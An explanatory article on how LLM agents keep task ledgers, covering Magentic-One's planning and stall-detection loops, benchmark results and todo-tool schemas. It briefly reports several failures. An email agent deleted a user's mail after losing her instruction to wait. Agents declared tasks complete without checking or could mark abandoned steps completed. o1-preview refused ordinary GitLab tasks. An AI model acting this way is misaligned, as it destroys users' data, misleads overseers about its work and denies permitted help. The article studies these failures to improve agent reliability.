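# Task ledgers and progress tracking in LLM agents: how planning and re-planning after errors are implemented and tested

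## What a task ledger records and why an agent keeps one

A task ledger is a written record that an AI agent keeps while working through a task with many steps. It holds what the agent has found out, the steps it plans to take and how far it has got. The agent reads it to choose its next step and to change course when something fails. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for the central record in a team of agents at Microsoft. Coding agents usually keep a todo list or a progress file for the same purpose, and "task ledger" is the general name for all of these records.

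### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model itself only turns text into text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions such as opening a web page or running a command. The actions the harness offers are the agent's tools.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

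Each model call "begins from scratch" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), so whatever the agent appears to remember is text that the harness has sent again. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations. In *Organize then Retrieve* (2026), the agent at step t produces the action aₜ from the request q, the newest observation oₜ and the trajectory so far, (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The trajectory grows with every step, while the request stays the same length.

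That growth eventually fills the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at one time. If each round adds 2,000 tokens (pieces of text about four characters long), the history reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 rounds. By then the harness has sent about ten million tokens in total, because it resends the earlier rounds every time. Bolin explains that caching the unchanged beginning of the prompt keeps the model's computation roughly proportional to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Caching doesn't enlarge the window, however, so when the conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter substitute.

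### How an agent loses its place

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy new, not refurbished, wireless headphones for under $200 and have them delivered to the office. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar purchase whose shortest route takes eight actions, from the search through the price filter to the checkout. Even in a task this short, the user's request is soon far back in the prompt, because each action can return a page full of products, menus and reviews, and a real run has detours.

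An agent working from that history alone can fail in several ways. In one run, it clicks "save address", the page reloads without confirming anything, and the agent skips a step by going on to the checkout as if the address were saved. In another, it clicks a filter that does not respond and keeps clicking it for the next ten rounds. In a third, it filters for new items, follows a link from a review to a different listing, and puts a "Renewed" pair in the cart because it has lost track of the requirement that the headphones be new.

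Wang and colleagues report failures similar to all of these. One web agent repeated a failed click over many steps, and another applied the "new" filter but later picked a renewed item. A command-line agent treated a command that had failed silently as a success and ran the commands that depended on it. Agents can also repeat finished work. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) simulates a procurement project in which the agent has already obtained an insurance certificate. When the user mentions the certificate again without asking for a new one, an agent that has only the conversation to go on orders a second one.

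One reason an agent forgets an instruction is that the text is no longer in its context. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an email agent to suggest deletions and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked as expected for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting her mail, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

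At other times the instruction is still in the window, but the model doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues use the term "catastrophic forgetting" only for this case, which includes their example of a repeated headphones-style purchase. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), some models began to break prohibitions as the conversation grew longer but kept following instructions to do something. A larger window would have helped Yue, but it does little for an instruction that is already in the window, so the harness has to repeat that instruction when it matters.

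Working from the raw history also creates a more general problem. A model that runs the loop has to work out "where am I in the task", as *LLM-as-Code* (2026) puts it, again in every round. It has to do this from a text that gets longer, and harder to use, long before the context window is full. *LLM-as-Code* proposes letting ordinary program code run the loop and calling the model only for particular pieces of work. A ledger is a smaller change, in which the model still runs the loop but reads its position from a short record instead of reconstructing it.

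### Facts, plan and progress

A ledger can hold three kinds of information, and many systems hold only one or two of them. For the headphone order they might look like this:

| Part | What it holds | Example entries |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What the user requires and what the agent has found out, with guesses marked as guesses | Under $200; new only; office address. Listing A is a renewed item. Listing B probably ships this week (unchecked). |
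| Plan | The steps that remain and the order they must come in | Add listing B to the cart, set the address, check the total, pay. |
| Progress | What has happened to each step | Search and filter done. Address: tried once, no confirmation from the page. |

Keeping the parts of the ledger separate is useful because they change for different reasons. A new observation changes the facts, a failure may change the plan, and almost every action changes the progress record. An agent that keeps a single block of notes and rewrites it after a failure can erase the list of completed steps and then repeat them. If the agent mixes guesses into the facts, it will later treat "probably ships this week" as something it checked.

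The agent in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) keeps a store of verified facts that it can add to, correct and delete from. When it judges that its history has become too long or cluttered, it clears the history and starts again with the original instructions, the question and the stored facts. It loses anything it did not record, so the quality of the record limits how well the rest of the run can go.

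Zhang and colleagues track progress by giving every step one of four statuses: to do, blocked, done or cancelled. A step is blocked while any step it depends on is unfinished. It becomes done only when there is a receipt, meaning checkable evidence, other than the agent's own statement, that the step was carried out. In the headphone order, a confirmation number from the shop is a receipt.

The agent, or the harness on its behalf, uses the record to decide what to do next, whether the work has stalled, and whether it is finished. It chooses the next step using both the plan and the progress, and checks the facts to see whether that step still makes sense.

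A stall is harder to see because no single snapshot of the ledger shows it. An entry such as "Address: tried once" is unremarkable at first but a warning if it is unchanged six rounds later, so the system has to compare the ledger with its earlier state or count attempts. MAST, a widely used list of the ways multi-agent systems fail, includes "step repetition", which the version in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines as needlessly going over completed steps without new context.

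To decide whether the work is finished, an agent has to compare the evidence with the request, because its plan may omit part of the request. If the agent left the delivery address out of its plan, it can tick off every step and still send the headphones to the wrong place. An agent can also make the opposite error, failing to notice that the request is already satisfied and continuing to work, which MAST lists as "unaware of termination".

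### Monitoring plans on the robot Shakey

Researchers faced these decisions half a century earlier with Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. A planning program, STRIPS, took a goal and a description of the world and worked out a sequence of actions. Another program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried them out. According to *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), PLANEX had to be able to determine at every step whether the actions so far had produced the expected results, which part of the plan still had to run, and whether that part could run in the current state of the world.

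STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions and by the statements about the world that it makes true or false. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) explains how PLANEX uses these descriptions to compute, for each point in the plan, a minimal set of statements, called a kernel, that must hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. For a plan of n actions, the final kernel Kₙ₊₁ contains the statements that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel Kᵢ contains the statements that prove the preconditions of action i, plus everything in Kᵢ₊₁ that action i does not bring about.

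Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first and stops at the first one that holds. If that is Kₙ₊₁, the task is finished. Otherwise, PLANEX carries out the action that follows that kernel. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan that will make one of them true, so that the robot can rejoin the old plan partway through.

Fikes describes how this should work when a robot with an inaccurate map has to push three boxes together. The plan has six actions. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into a box that is missing from the map, photographs it, adds it to the map and tries another route. Box 1 is not there when it arrives, and while correcting the map it finds that box 1 is already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. Then a door that the map shows as open is shut, no kernel holds, and STRIPS plans a detour through another room.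 Once box 3 is in the right room, the robot returns to the original plan for the last push.

PLANEX works out progress from its current model of the world instead of keeping a checklist of completed steps, so it treats a failed push as unfinished and skips a push that turns out to be unnecessary. This requires a world simple enough to describe in logical statements that a program can try to prove, and few web or office tasks take place in one. PLANEX also doesn't count attempts, so it would go on retrying an action if the preconditions kept holding and the effect never appeared.

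### Plans as text

The idea returned with language models in a much looser form, with the plan written in ordinary sentences and the model judging whether a step had worked. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model writes short "thoughts" between its actions to make a plan, track progress and adjust after a surprise. The plan exists only in the growing transcript, and the researchers already noticed agents getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

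BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released in 2023, moved the tasks into a list outside the transcript. A script takes the first task, has the model carry it out, and uses the result to add and reorder tasks. Nakajima modelled this on his own working day, according to Fast Company Middle East. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) asked a model to plan before solving a problem, mainly to keep it from skipping reasoning steps. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) drew on both. It uses a planner to write out the steps and an agent to carry them out, which requires more calls to the model.

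Coding agents have since added tools for updating the plan. Codex, for example, gives its model one alongside the tools for running commands and searching the web.

### Benchmarks and ablations

Researchers test ledgers mostly on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check of the outcome. A benchmark for re-planning has to let the agent go wrong and recover. Fourney and colleagues avoided tests built from recordings of past browsing sessions for this reason, since an agent cannot leave the recorded path. The benchmarks that matter most for ledgers are these:

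- GAIA asks questions that take some mix of web browsing, reading files, data analysis and coding to answer.
- WebArena gives the agent errands on working websites built for the test, such as a shop and a forum.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 human-checked issues from open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the code so that the tests pass.
- SWE-bench Pro follows the same pattern with longer changes, often across several files.
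- Terminal-Bench sets tasks at a command line, such as compiling a program or configuring a server, and tests the result.
- τ²-bench puts the agent in customer service, where it talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a written policy, for instance an airline's.

A high benchmark score does not show that the ledger caused it, because the model, the tools and the rest of the harness also contribute. Researchers separate these contributions with an ablation, which removes one component and compares the results with those of the complete system. To test the thoughts in ReAct, Yao and colleagues deleted them from the worked examples in the prompt, kept the actions and observations, and ran this reduced version, "Act", on the same questions. A ledger can be tested by running the same model with the same tools on the same tasks, with and without the ledger. Removing it also shortens the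 prompt and often saves model calls, so a careful comparison has to account for those differences.

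## Running the ledger loop: Magentic-One step by step

Magentic-One keeps its facts and plan in one record and its progress in another, and it updates each at a fixed point in the loop, so a reader can follow the ledger through a whole task. Microsoft released the system as open-source code in November 2024. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, holds both records and directs four other agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens local files, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. (ComputerTerminal contains no language model; it just executes the code or commands it receives.)

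The Orchestrator runs two nested loops. In the outer loop, it writes the task ledger, which contains the facts, some guesses and the plan. In the inner loop, it assesses progress, writes a progress ledger and gives one agent an instruction, then repeats these steps after the agent reports back. It leaves the inner loop when it judges the request complete, or returns to the outer loop to write a new plan if the team has stalled too often.

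### The outer loop

When a request arrives, the Orchestrator fills in four lists before it plans anything:

- facts that the user gave or that it has verified
- facts to look up, for instance by searching the web
- facts to derive, by reasoning or by running a program
- educated guesses

Fourney and colleagues intend the guesses to record what the model has memorised, some of which is wrong. An agent might fall back on a guess only when it is stuck, or when time is running out and any answer is better than none. The Orchestrator revises the guesses as new information comes in.

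The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its team members and writes the plan, a sequence of steps in ordinary sentences with an agent assigned to each. Fourney and colleagues treat the plan as a hint, much like chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers), and the Orchestrator can depart from it in any round.

Each time the plan changes, all the agents clear their contexts and reset their states. A team that has spent ten rounds on the wrong website therefore starts the new plan without those rounds in its prompts. Like the agent in *Don't Lose the Thread*, the agents lose anything missing from the notes, and here that can include what they have already tried.

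### The inner loop

The Orchestrator starts each round by answering five questions, using the task ledger and the conversation so far:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team looping or repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent get?

The five answers are the progress ledger. A "yes" to question 1 ends the run, and questions 4 and 5 produce the next action. Questions 2 and 3 determine a stall counter, which goes up by one whenever the Orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. When the counter passes 2, the Orchestrator breaks out of the inner loop. This gives the agents a few chances to recover from minor errors on their own before the Orchestrator gives up on the plan.

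The counter measures rounds, which vary a lot in size. WebSurfer turns each instruction into a single action, such as a search, a click or a scroll, so three stalled rounds can be as little as three clicks, whereas Coder writes a complete new program in one round. WebSurfer also has some larger actions, which summarise a whole page or answer a question about it, so the Orchestrator doesn't have to keep telling it to scroll down.

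Back in the outer loop, the Orchestrator reflects on what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what it might do differently. It updates the task ledger, revises the plan and starts a new inner loop. The cycle continues until the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the run reaches a limit on attempts or time. The Orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and the ledger, and gives either a final answer or its best guess. GAIA marks each answer right or wrong, so guessing can raise the score but not lower it. Guessing is less clearly a good idea when users cannot tell a guess from a final answer.

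### One GAIA question, round by round

One GAIA question is which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart, going east from the westernmost to the easternmost. The answer must contain only the city names, in alphabetical order and separated by a comma. Fourney and colleagues explain that answering the question requires searching for each president's birth city, finding the coordinates of those cities, and comparing them. The run below is invented but follows the rules of their system.

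The middle column below shows a ledger the Orchestrator might write before the first round. The right-hand column shows the same ledger after the team stalls and the Orchestrator re-plans.

| Part of the task ledger | At the start | After the re-plan |
|---|---|---|
| Given or verified facts | Only births in US cities count. The answer is two names in alphabetical order. | As before, plus the birth city of every president. Honolulu is the westernmost. The page with a table of coordinates does not load. |
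| Facts to look up | Every president's birth city; the coordinates of each city | The longitudes of Braintree, Milton and Brookline |
| Facts to derive | The westernmost and easternmost cities | The easternmost of the three |
| Educated guesses | Honolulu (Obama) is the westernmost; Brookline, Massachusetts (Kennedy) is the easternmost | The easternmost city is in Massachusetts |
| Plan | WebSurfer finds the birth cities, then the coordinates. Coder writes a program to sort them, and ComputerTerminal runs it. | WebSurfer finds the three longitudes. Coder sorts them. |

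The inner loop might then run like this:

| Round | What the Orchestrator finds | Counter | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing has happened yet | 0 | WebSurfer: search for a list of presidents' birthplaces |
| 2 | The results include a list | 0 | WebSurfer: open it |
| 3 | The list is open | 0 | WebSurfer: read off every birth city |
| 4 | All the cities are in the conversation | 0 | WebSurfer: search for their coordinates |
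| 5 | The results cover one city each: no progress | 1 | WebSurfer: search for one table with all of them |
| 6 | One result looks like such a table | 0 | WebSurfer: open it |
| 7 | The page does not load: no progress | 1 | WebSurfer: open it again |
| 8 | Same error: a loop | 2 | WebSurfer: reload the page |
| 9 | Same error: a loop | 3 | None; return to the outer loop |
| 10 | New plan, nothing tried yet | 0 | WebSurfer: search for the longitudes of Braintree, Milton and Brookline |
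| 11 | About 71.00, 71.07 and 71.12 degrees west | 0 | None; the request is satisfied |

The Orchestrator answers "Braintree, Honolulu". It skips Coder, which the plan still mentions, because comparing three numbers doesn't need a program.

In round 9, the reflection step gets the team unstuck by dropping the requirement to find the coordinates of every birthplace. The team's list already rules out almost all of them. The Orchestrator could have noticed this in round 4, but the inner loop checks only whether the team is making progress, and the team mostly was until round 7.

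The list of guesses gives the Orchestrator a fallback. If the run had reached its time limit in round 9, the Orchestrator would have had only its original guess and would have answered "Brookline, Honolulu", which is wrong by about a tenth of a degree. An agent can also find the right birthplace and give the wrong name for it. John Adams and John Quincy Adams were born in a part of Braintree that now belongs to the city of Quincy, and GAIA compares each answer with a single target string, so the wrong name scores nothing.

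### Results in October 2024

Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One on GAIA, WebArena and AssistantBench, a set of 214 questions that require research on live websites. One AssistantBench question asks which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15. They used the same configuration for all three benchmarks, apart from login instructions, notes on the test websites and the format of the final answer. One version used GPT-4o for every agent with a model, and a second replaced it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview in the Orchestrator's outer loop and in Coder.

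| Benchmark | GPT-4o only | With o1-preview | Best other system listed | GPT-4 alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, test set | 32.3% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 6.7% | 92% |
| AssistantBench, accuracy with partial credit | 25.3% | 27.7% | 26.4% | 16.5% | not given |
| WebArena | 32.8% | not run | 57.1% | 14.9% | 78.2% |

With 300 test questions, the GAIA scores have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so 38.0% and 40.5% are statistically indistinguishable. Two systems did significantly better on WebArena. Fourney and colleagues report no o1-preview result for WebArena because the model refused 26% of the tasks on the GitLab site and 12% of those on the shop's administration pages. It refused, for example, to create a group with three named members.

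WebArena has no hidden test set, so the Magentic-One team split its tasks into one part for debugging and another that they looked at only once. The system completed 35.1% of the debugging tasks and 30.5% of the unseen ones. The team attributed the gap to mild overfitting, although a gap of that size could also be chance.

All of these runs took place between August and October 2024, on models that OpenAI has since replaced. Microsoft's current sample code for the same design uses gpt-5.4-mini by default. The 38% is therefore not an estimate of what the loop would score on GAIA today.

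### What the ablation removed

To find out how much the ledgers contributed, Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one from AutoGen, the Microsoft framework they built the system on. The replacement only chooses which agent speaks next. They ran both versions with GPT-4o on GAIA's 165 validation questions, and performance dropped by 31% without the ledgers. Removing one of the other agents lowered performance by between 21% (Coder or ComputerTerminal) and 39% (FileSurfer).

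These must be relative drops, not percentage points. The chart counts correctly answered tasks, and the GPT-4o version scored 32.3% on the test set. If its validation score was similar, removing FileSurfer could not have lowered it by 39 points. On the same assumption, the full team answered about 53 of the 165 questions correctly and the team without ledgers about 37, a drop of roughly ten percentage points. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, as Fourney and colleagues treat systems in their main comparison, the 16-question gap is barely statistically significant.

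The drop is evidence that the Orchestrator as a whole is useful, but it doesn't show how much the ledgers contribute. The simpler version had no ledgers, but it also had no planning, progress tracking, loop detection or explicit instructions to the other agents. Any of these could account for much of the drop. Without instructions, for example, WebSurfer has to work out from the general conversation which page to open next. That alone could lead to many wrong answers, even with ledgers.

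A cleaner test would keep the Orchestrator's five questions and instructions and remove only the stored facts and plan. Another would keep the ledgers but turn off re-planning, to measure how often a second plan makes a failing run succeed. Later experiments on other systems remove fewer components at a time. This ablation also doesn't support the stall threshold of 2, since it compares a system with a stall counter to one without.

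The ablation logs also contain incidental examples of agents adapting to missing tools. When a task required running a program but Coder and ComputerTerminal were absent, the remaining agents had FileSurfer read the code and predict its output. When a task involved a PDF but FileSurfer was absent, the team looked for a PDF viewer online.

### What went wrong in the logs

Fourney and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for recurring faults in the logs. For each task, the model wrote a post-mortem identifying the root cause of failure, then gave it a few descriptive labels. Starting from a sample of 200 logs, it merged similar labels in repeated passes until the set stabilized. The researchers then applied the final labels to the validation logs from all three benchmarks.

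The most common label was for agents that repeated unproductive actions without changing their approach. WebSurfer repeated failing searches without altering the query, and agents clicked the same parts of a page several times. In some runs the Orchestrator kept telling agents to follow the same flawed approach. During development, the agents kept trying to log in to a misconfigured site until it suspended the account. The second most common label was for tasks that the team marked as complete without enough checking. Inefficient navigation came third and was especially frequent on WebArena.

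The two most common faults are looping and stopping too early, which the first three questions of the progress ledger are meant to catch. They occur even though the Orchestrator asks in every round whether the team is looping and whether the request is satisfied. The likely reason is that the stall counter rises only when the model itself judges that the team has stalled. If the Orchestrator counts each failing click as progress ("the page responded"), the counter stays at zero and the Orchestrator never returns to the outer loop. In the birthplace example, a model that is confident about Kennedy could mark the request satisfied in round 4, as soon as it sees Brookline on the list, and no later step would catch the mistake.

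Another label, for ignored error messages, fits this explanation. Agents reopened hotel booking pages that already displayed "No results found" and repeatedly ignored the same Python error. A program could have detected these repeated messages without any judgement from the model.

GPT-4o played most of the roles in the team, and it also wrote the post-mortems and applied the labels in the error analysis. It may therefore have missed some faults in the logs for the same reason that it made them. The labels also measure how often a fault occurred, not how many tasks failed because of it. Some logs with inefficient steps still ended in a correct answer.

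### Overhead on short tasks

Fourney and colleagues noticed that Magentic-One seemed to compare better with its rivals on hard tasks than on easy ones. They suggest that the loop adds a fixed overhead, which helps on long tasks but creates extra opportunities for error on short ones. This is plausible, because even for a task that needs one search, the Orchestrator fills in four lists, writes a plan and answers five questions per round, and a wrong answer to any of them can misdirect the run. Most problems also took dozens of iterations and model calls, perhaps costing several dollars and taking tens of minutes each.

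The paper's figures support the idea only in part. On AssistantBench, which fits it, the o1-preview version of Magentic-One scored 73.4% on the easy questions against 81% for the best rival, while on the hard ones Magentic-One was ahead, with 14.8% against 13.3%. The GAIA results show the opposite pattern, with the o1-preview version slightly ahead of the best rival at the easiest level (54.8% against 53.8%) and behind it at both harder levels. On WebArena, according to the paper, the system falls behind a rival called WebPilot mainly on the forum tasks, which are the easiest by score. But the gap is just as large on the GitLab tasks, which are among the harder ones. These comparisons are also between whole systems with different tools and prompts, so even a consistent pattern would not show that the ledger caused the difference.

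### The design in Microsoft's later software

Microsoft has kept the two ledgers but changed the software around them. The original ran directly on AutoGen's core library. According to the AutoGen guide by Fourney and colleagues, Microsoft then ported it to a higher-level library, where the Orchestrator can manage any set of agents, not only the original four. The guide's first example asks a single assistant for a different proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a ledger loop of this kind doesn't require a team, although Fourney and colleagues tested it with one.

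Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._magentic_one._magentic_one_group_chat* gives the defaults. A run stops after 20 turns, which looks tight for a system that needed dozens of iterations on most problems in the original tests. The team may stall at most three times before the Orchestrator re-plans. If the third stall triggers the new plan, the default matches the original experiments; if the fourth does, it allows one more stalled round. The software also raises an error if the progress ledger lacks a required field or the Orchestrator names an agent that is not on the team.

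Microsoft has since rebuilt the pattern in a newer product, Agent Framework, with prompts from the original system. There the Orchestrator is called the manager. The pattern was at first available only in Python. According to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), it is now stable in both Python and .NET. The sample code sets three limits:

| Limit | Original experiments | AutoGen default | Agent Framework sample |
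|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls before a re-plan | Re-plan when the counter passes 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rounds | A configurable limit on attempts or time | 20 | 10 |
| Re-plans | No separate limit | No separate limit | 2 |

Fourney and colleagues describe how the stall counter goes up but give no rule for bringing it down, which matters on long tasks. If the counter never fell, three unrelated dead links over forty rounds would be enough to discard a working plan. Lowering the counter after a good round keeps isolated failures from triggering a re-plan, but it can also miss a team that alternates between useful and wasted steps. Microsoft's Agent Framework counts consecutive rounds without progress, and the manager resets and re-plans when the count exceeds the maximum.

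With a maximum of 3, the manager therefore re-plans on the fourth stalled round. Under the sample limits, the birthplace run would fail because the re-plan would come too late. The counter would be at 3 in round 9, the team would try the dead page once more, and the manager would re-plan in round 10, the last one allowed. The limit of two re-plans would not affect that run. A team that stalled in every round would use both re-plans by round 8, leaving two rounds for its third plan.

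The largest change is that a person can review the plan. Before the work starts, and again when a stall triggers a re-plan, the software can pause and show the user the proposed plan. After a stall, it also shows the current progress ledger and a flag indicating why the plan changed. The user approves the plan or sends back comments, which the manager uses to revise it. Microsoft enables this review by default in .NET but not in Python. The review gives someone other than the model a chance to catch a bad plan, but a stall that the manager fails to notice isn't counted, so it never triggers a review.

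Microsoft warns in its documentation that the general version's performance outside the original Magentic-One design is "untested". In *NET*, a bug report on GitHub, Trojel describes a version that worked with GPT-4o and gpt-4.1 but stalled with gpt-5 and other newer OpenAI models because the manager never called any agent. This is one user's experience, and the report does not establish the cause.

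Microsoft's training material *Use Magentic orchestration* advises developers to avoid the pattern when a task is simple or has a fixed solution path, when speed is the priority, and when they expect frequent stalls with no clear way out. In the last case, the Orchestrator would keep clearing the agents' contexts and writing new plans that run into the same obstacle.

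## Choosing the form of the record: lists, graphs and fact tables

Magentic-One writes its facts and plan as prose and answers five fixed questions about progress. Other designs differ. Steps can form a flat list or a dependency graph, and entries can be free text or fixed fields. An update can replace the whole record or change one item. The record can be stored in the prompt, in the harness's memory or on disk, and either every agent or only one can write to it.

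### Todo tools in coding agents

The plainest records are the todo tools of coding agents. Codex has one called `update_plan`. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a set of four Task tools, or a simpler tool called TodoWrite if the developer changes a setting. (By default, Anthropic now provides them only to its older models.) OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* and the reference pages from Anthropic give the exact schemas, meaning the fields that a call to each tool may contain:

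| | `update_plan` | TodoWrite | Task tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a step | step | content, plus a label to show while the step is under way | subject, description, optional label |
| Statuses | pending, in progress, completed | the same three | the same three, plus deleted |
| Dependencies | none | none | tasks that this one blocks, tasks that block it |
| Owner | none | none | yes |
| Reason for a change | one optional explanation per update | none | none |
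| What an update sends | the whole list | the whole list | changes to one task, by ID |

OpenAI allows at most one step in progress at a time. That rule and the three statuses appear only in descriptions that the model reads, so a harness has to check every call to enforce them.

OpenAI's standard prompt also instructs the model to mark every step as done, blocked (with a reason and a question for the user) or cancelled (with a reason) before finishing, but the tool has no status for blocked or cancelled. An agent that gives up on a step can therefore either falsely mark it completed or drop it from the list and record the reason elsewhere. One version of Agent Client Protocol's *Agent Plan*, a specification for how coding agents report their plans to programs such as code editors, has the same three statuses as OpenAI's tool. A draft adds "cancelled" as a fourth.

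In Claude Code, a task starts as pending. According to Anthropic, Claude marks it in progress when the work begins and completed when the work succeeds, and deletes it if it is no longer needed. Zhang and colleagues make "blocked" a status, but in Claude Code the model or the harness infers it from the list of tasks blocking the task.

In this schema, an update can add a dependency but cannot remove one, so an agent whose new plan makes a link obsolete would probably have to delete the task and create it again. The tools that read the list cannot return a deleted task's status, so the list does not show that the agent planned the step or why it gave up. The schema also has no field for a receipt. An agent could store one in a general-purpose metadata field, but the documented outputs omit that field, so the agent would have to put the receipt in the task's description to see it again.

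### One task as a list and as a graph

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for five changes to an invoicing website. The agent has fixed the date format and is now writing a function that exports invoices as CSV, a plain-text spreadsheet format. The export button needs that function. The upload limit is unrelated to the rest, and the user has decided against an Excel export. As a flat list with a "cancelled" status, the record looks like this:

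```
[{"step":"Fix the date format on invoices","status":"completed"},
 {"step":"Write the CSV export function","status":"in_progress"},
 {"step":"Add the export button to the page","status":"pending"},
 {"step":"Raise the upload limit to 20 MB","status":"pending"},
 {"step":"Write the Excel export function","status":"cancelled"}]
```

As a graph, each step also has an ID and a list of the steps it needs:

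```
[{"id":1,"step":"Fix the date format on invoices","status":"completed","needs":[]},
 {"id":2,"step":"Write the CSV export function","status":"in_progress","needs":[]},
 {"id":3,"step":"Add the export button to the page","status":"pending","needs":[2]},
 {"id":4,"step":"Raise the upload limit to 20 MB","status":"pending","needs":[]},
 {"id":5,"step":"Write the Excel export function","status":"cancelled","needs":[]}]
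```

| Question | Flat list | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent doing now, and what is left? | Answered | Answered |
| Could a second agent start on the upload limit now? | Not recorded | Yes, it needs nothing |
| If the CSV function fails, what else is affected? | Not recorded | The export button |
| Why is there no Excel export? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Has the agent really fixed the date format? | Only its own word | Only its own word |

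Adding a reason field to either form would answer the fourth question and use about eight more tokens. Neither form has a place to record the evidence needed to answer the last question.

At about four characters per token, the list takes about 80 tokens and the graph about 103. If the harness includes the record in the model's input every round, a 100-round run uses about 8,000 tokens for the list or 10,300 for the graph. A run of that length can send ten million tokens in total, so size is a poor reason to prefer a list when the record is short.

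Updating the record can use far more tokens than reading it. To mark the CSV function as completed, the model has to write out all 80 tokens again if the tool replaces the whole list, but only about nine if the tool changes one item. The gap widens with the length of the plan. A list of 50 steps of this size is 800 tokens, so an agent that sends it once per step writes 40,000 tokens, while two single-item changes per step come to about 900 in total. The old copies also stay in the transcript until the harness compacts it, and 40,000 tokens would take up a fifth of a 200,000-token window.

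When the model replaces the whole list, it needs no IDs, and one call can close a step, open the next, and reorder or reword the plan. But the model may leave a step out by accident, and the harness cannot distinguish this from a deliberate deletion. Updating a single item can't lose the others, but the model must name the right task in the right format. Anthropic notes that Claude Code repairs some small format errors, such as a call that uses "id" where the tool expects "taskId".

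For one agent working through steps in order, the order of the list already provides most of the information a graph would add. The model also has to maintain the graph's links, and a mistaken link can hold up a step that is ready to start. A graph is more useful when several agents can work at once. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents for mathematical research that uses both forms. The orchestrator uses a graph of subtasks and their dependencies to send independent lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) to different agents at the same time. It uses a separate task ledger, with columns for ID, task, owner and status, to see who is responsible for each task and how far they have got.

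There is little evidence for preferring a graph to a list. MechMath solved 11 mathematical problems over two months, but that result comes from the whole system and doesn't show how much the graph or the ledger contributed. OpenAI tells developers that `update_plan` "should be most performant" for its Codex models, but gives no figures.

### Records of facts, failures and evidence

A todo list holds the plan and the progress but none of the facts. Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, describe a web-browsing agent whose ledger holds all three:

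| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Goal | The user's task, which never changes |
| Plan | A list of subgoals, open to revision, with the current one marked |
| Recent steps | The last three actions and their outcomes |
| Facts | Each with a category (such as observation, constraint or preference), a confidence and the step it came from |
| Dead ends | What failed, on which page, and a cause such as "network" or "rate limit" |
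| Checkpoints | Landmarks such as a login, an applied filter or an item in the cart |
| Notes | Short summaries of finished subgoals |

In the headphone order from the first section, "listing B ships this week" would be recorded as a low-confidence fact, along with the step it came from, so the agent could tell it apart from the user's $200 limit. The checkpoints help the system detect when the agent has returned to an earlier state, such as a page from before it applied the "new" filter.

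Mostafa and Saha model the ledger on human memory. They keep only three recent steps because some psychologists put the number of items that a person can actively handle at about four. They leave experiments that remove single components to future work, so nothing yet shows that three is better than two or ten, or that the ledger helps at all. They do report a success rate of 89.47% on 66 difficult web tasks, which is a score for the whole system. (It is also an odd one, since they give no partial credit and 59 successes out of 66 would be 89.39%.)

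In one run of 41 rounds, they also found that each copy of the ledger took about 1,080 tokens, or 2% of a prompt of roughly 53,500. A record with all of these parts is more than ten times as long as the five-step list above, but still a small share of the prompt.

The evidence ledger in *Omni-Decision*, by Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), has a further job, which is to determine when the agent may answer. Their system handles questions that require watching video, listening to audio, searching the web and calculating. At step t, the ledger Sₜ has four parts:

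- Uₜ, the open needs, which are the things the agent still has to find out. Each is either blocking or supplementary.
- Fₜ, the slots for facts and calculated values that the question calls for, empty until the system has verified a value.
- Eₜ, the confirmed evidence, with its source and, for a video, the time at which it appears.
- Cₜ, the conflicts between observations that nobody has resolved.

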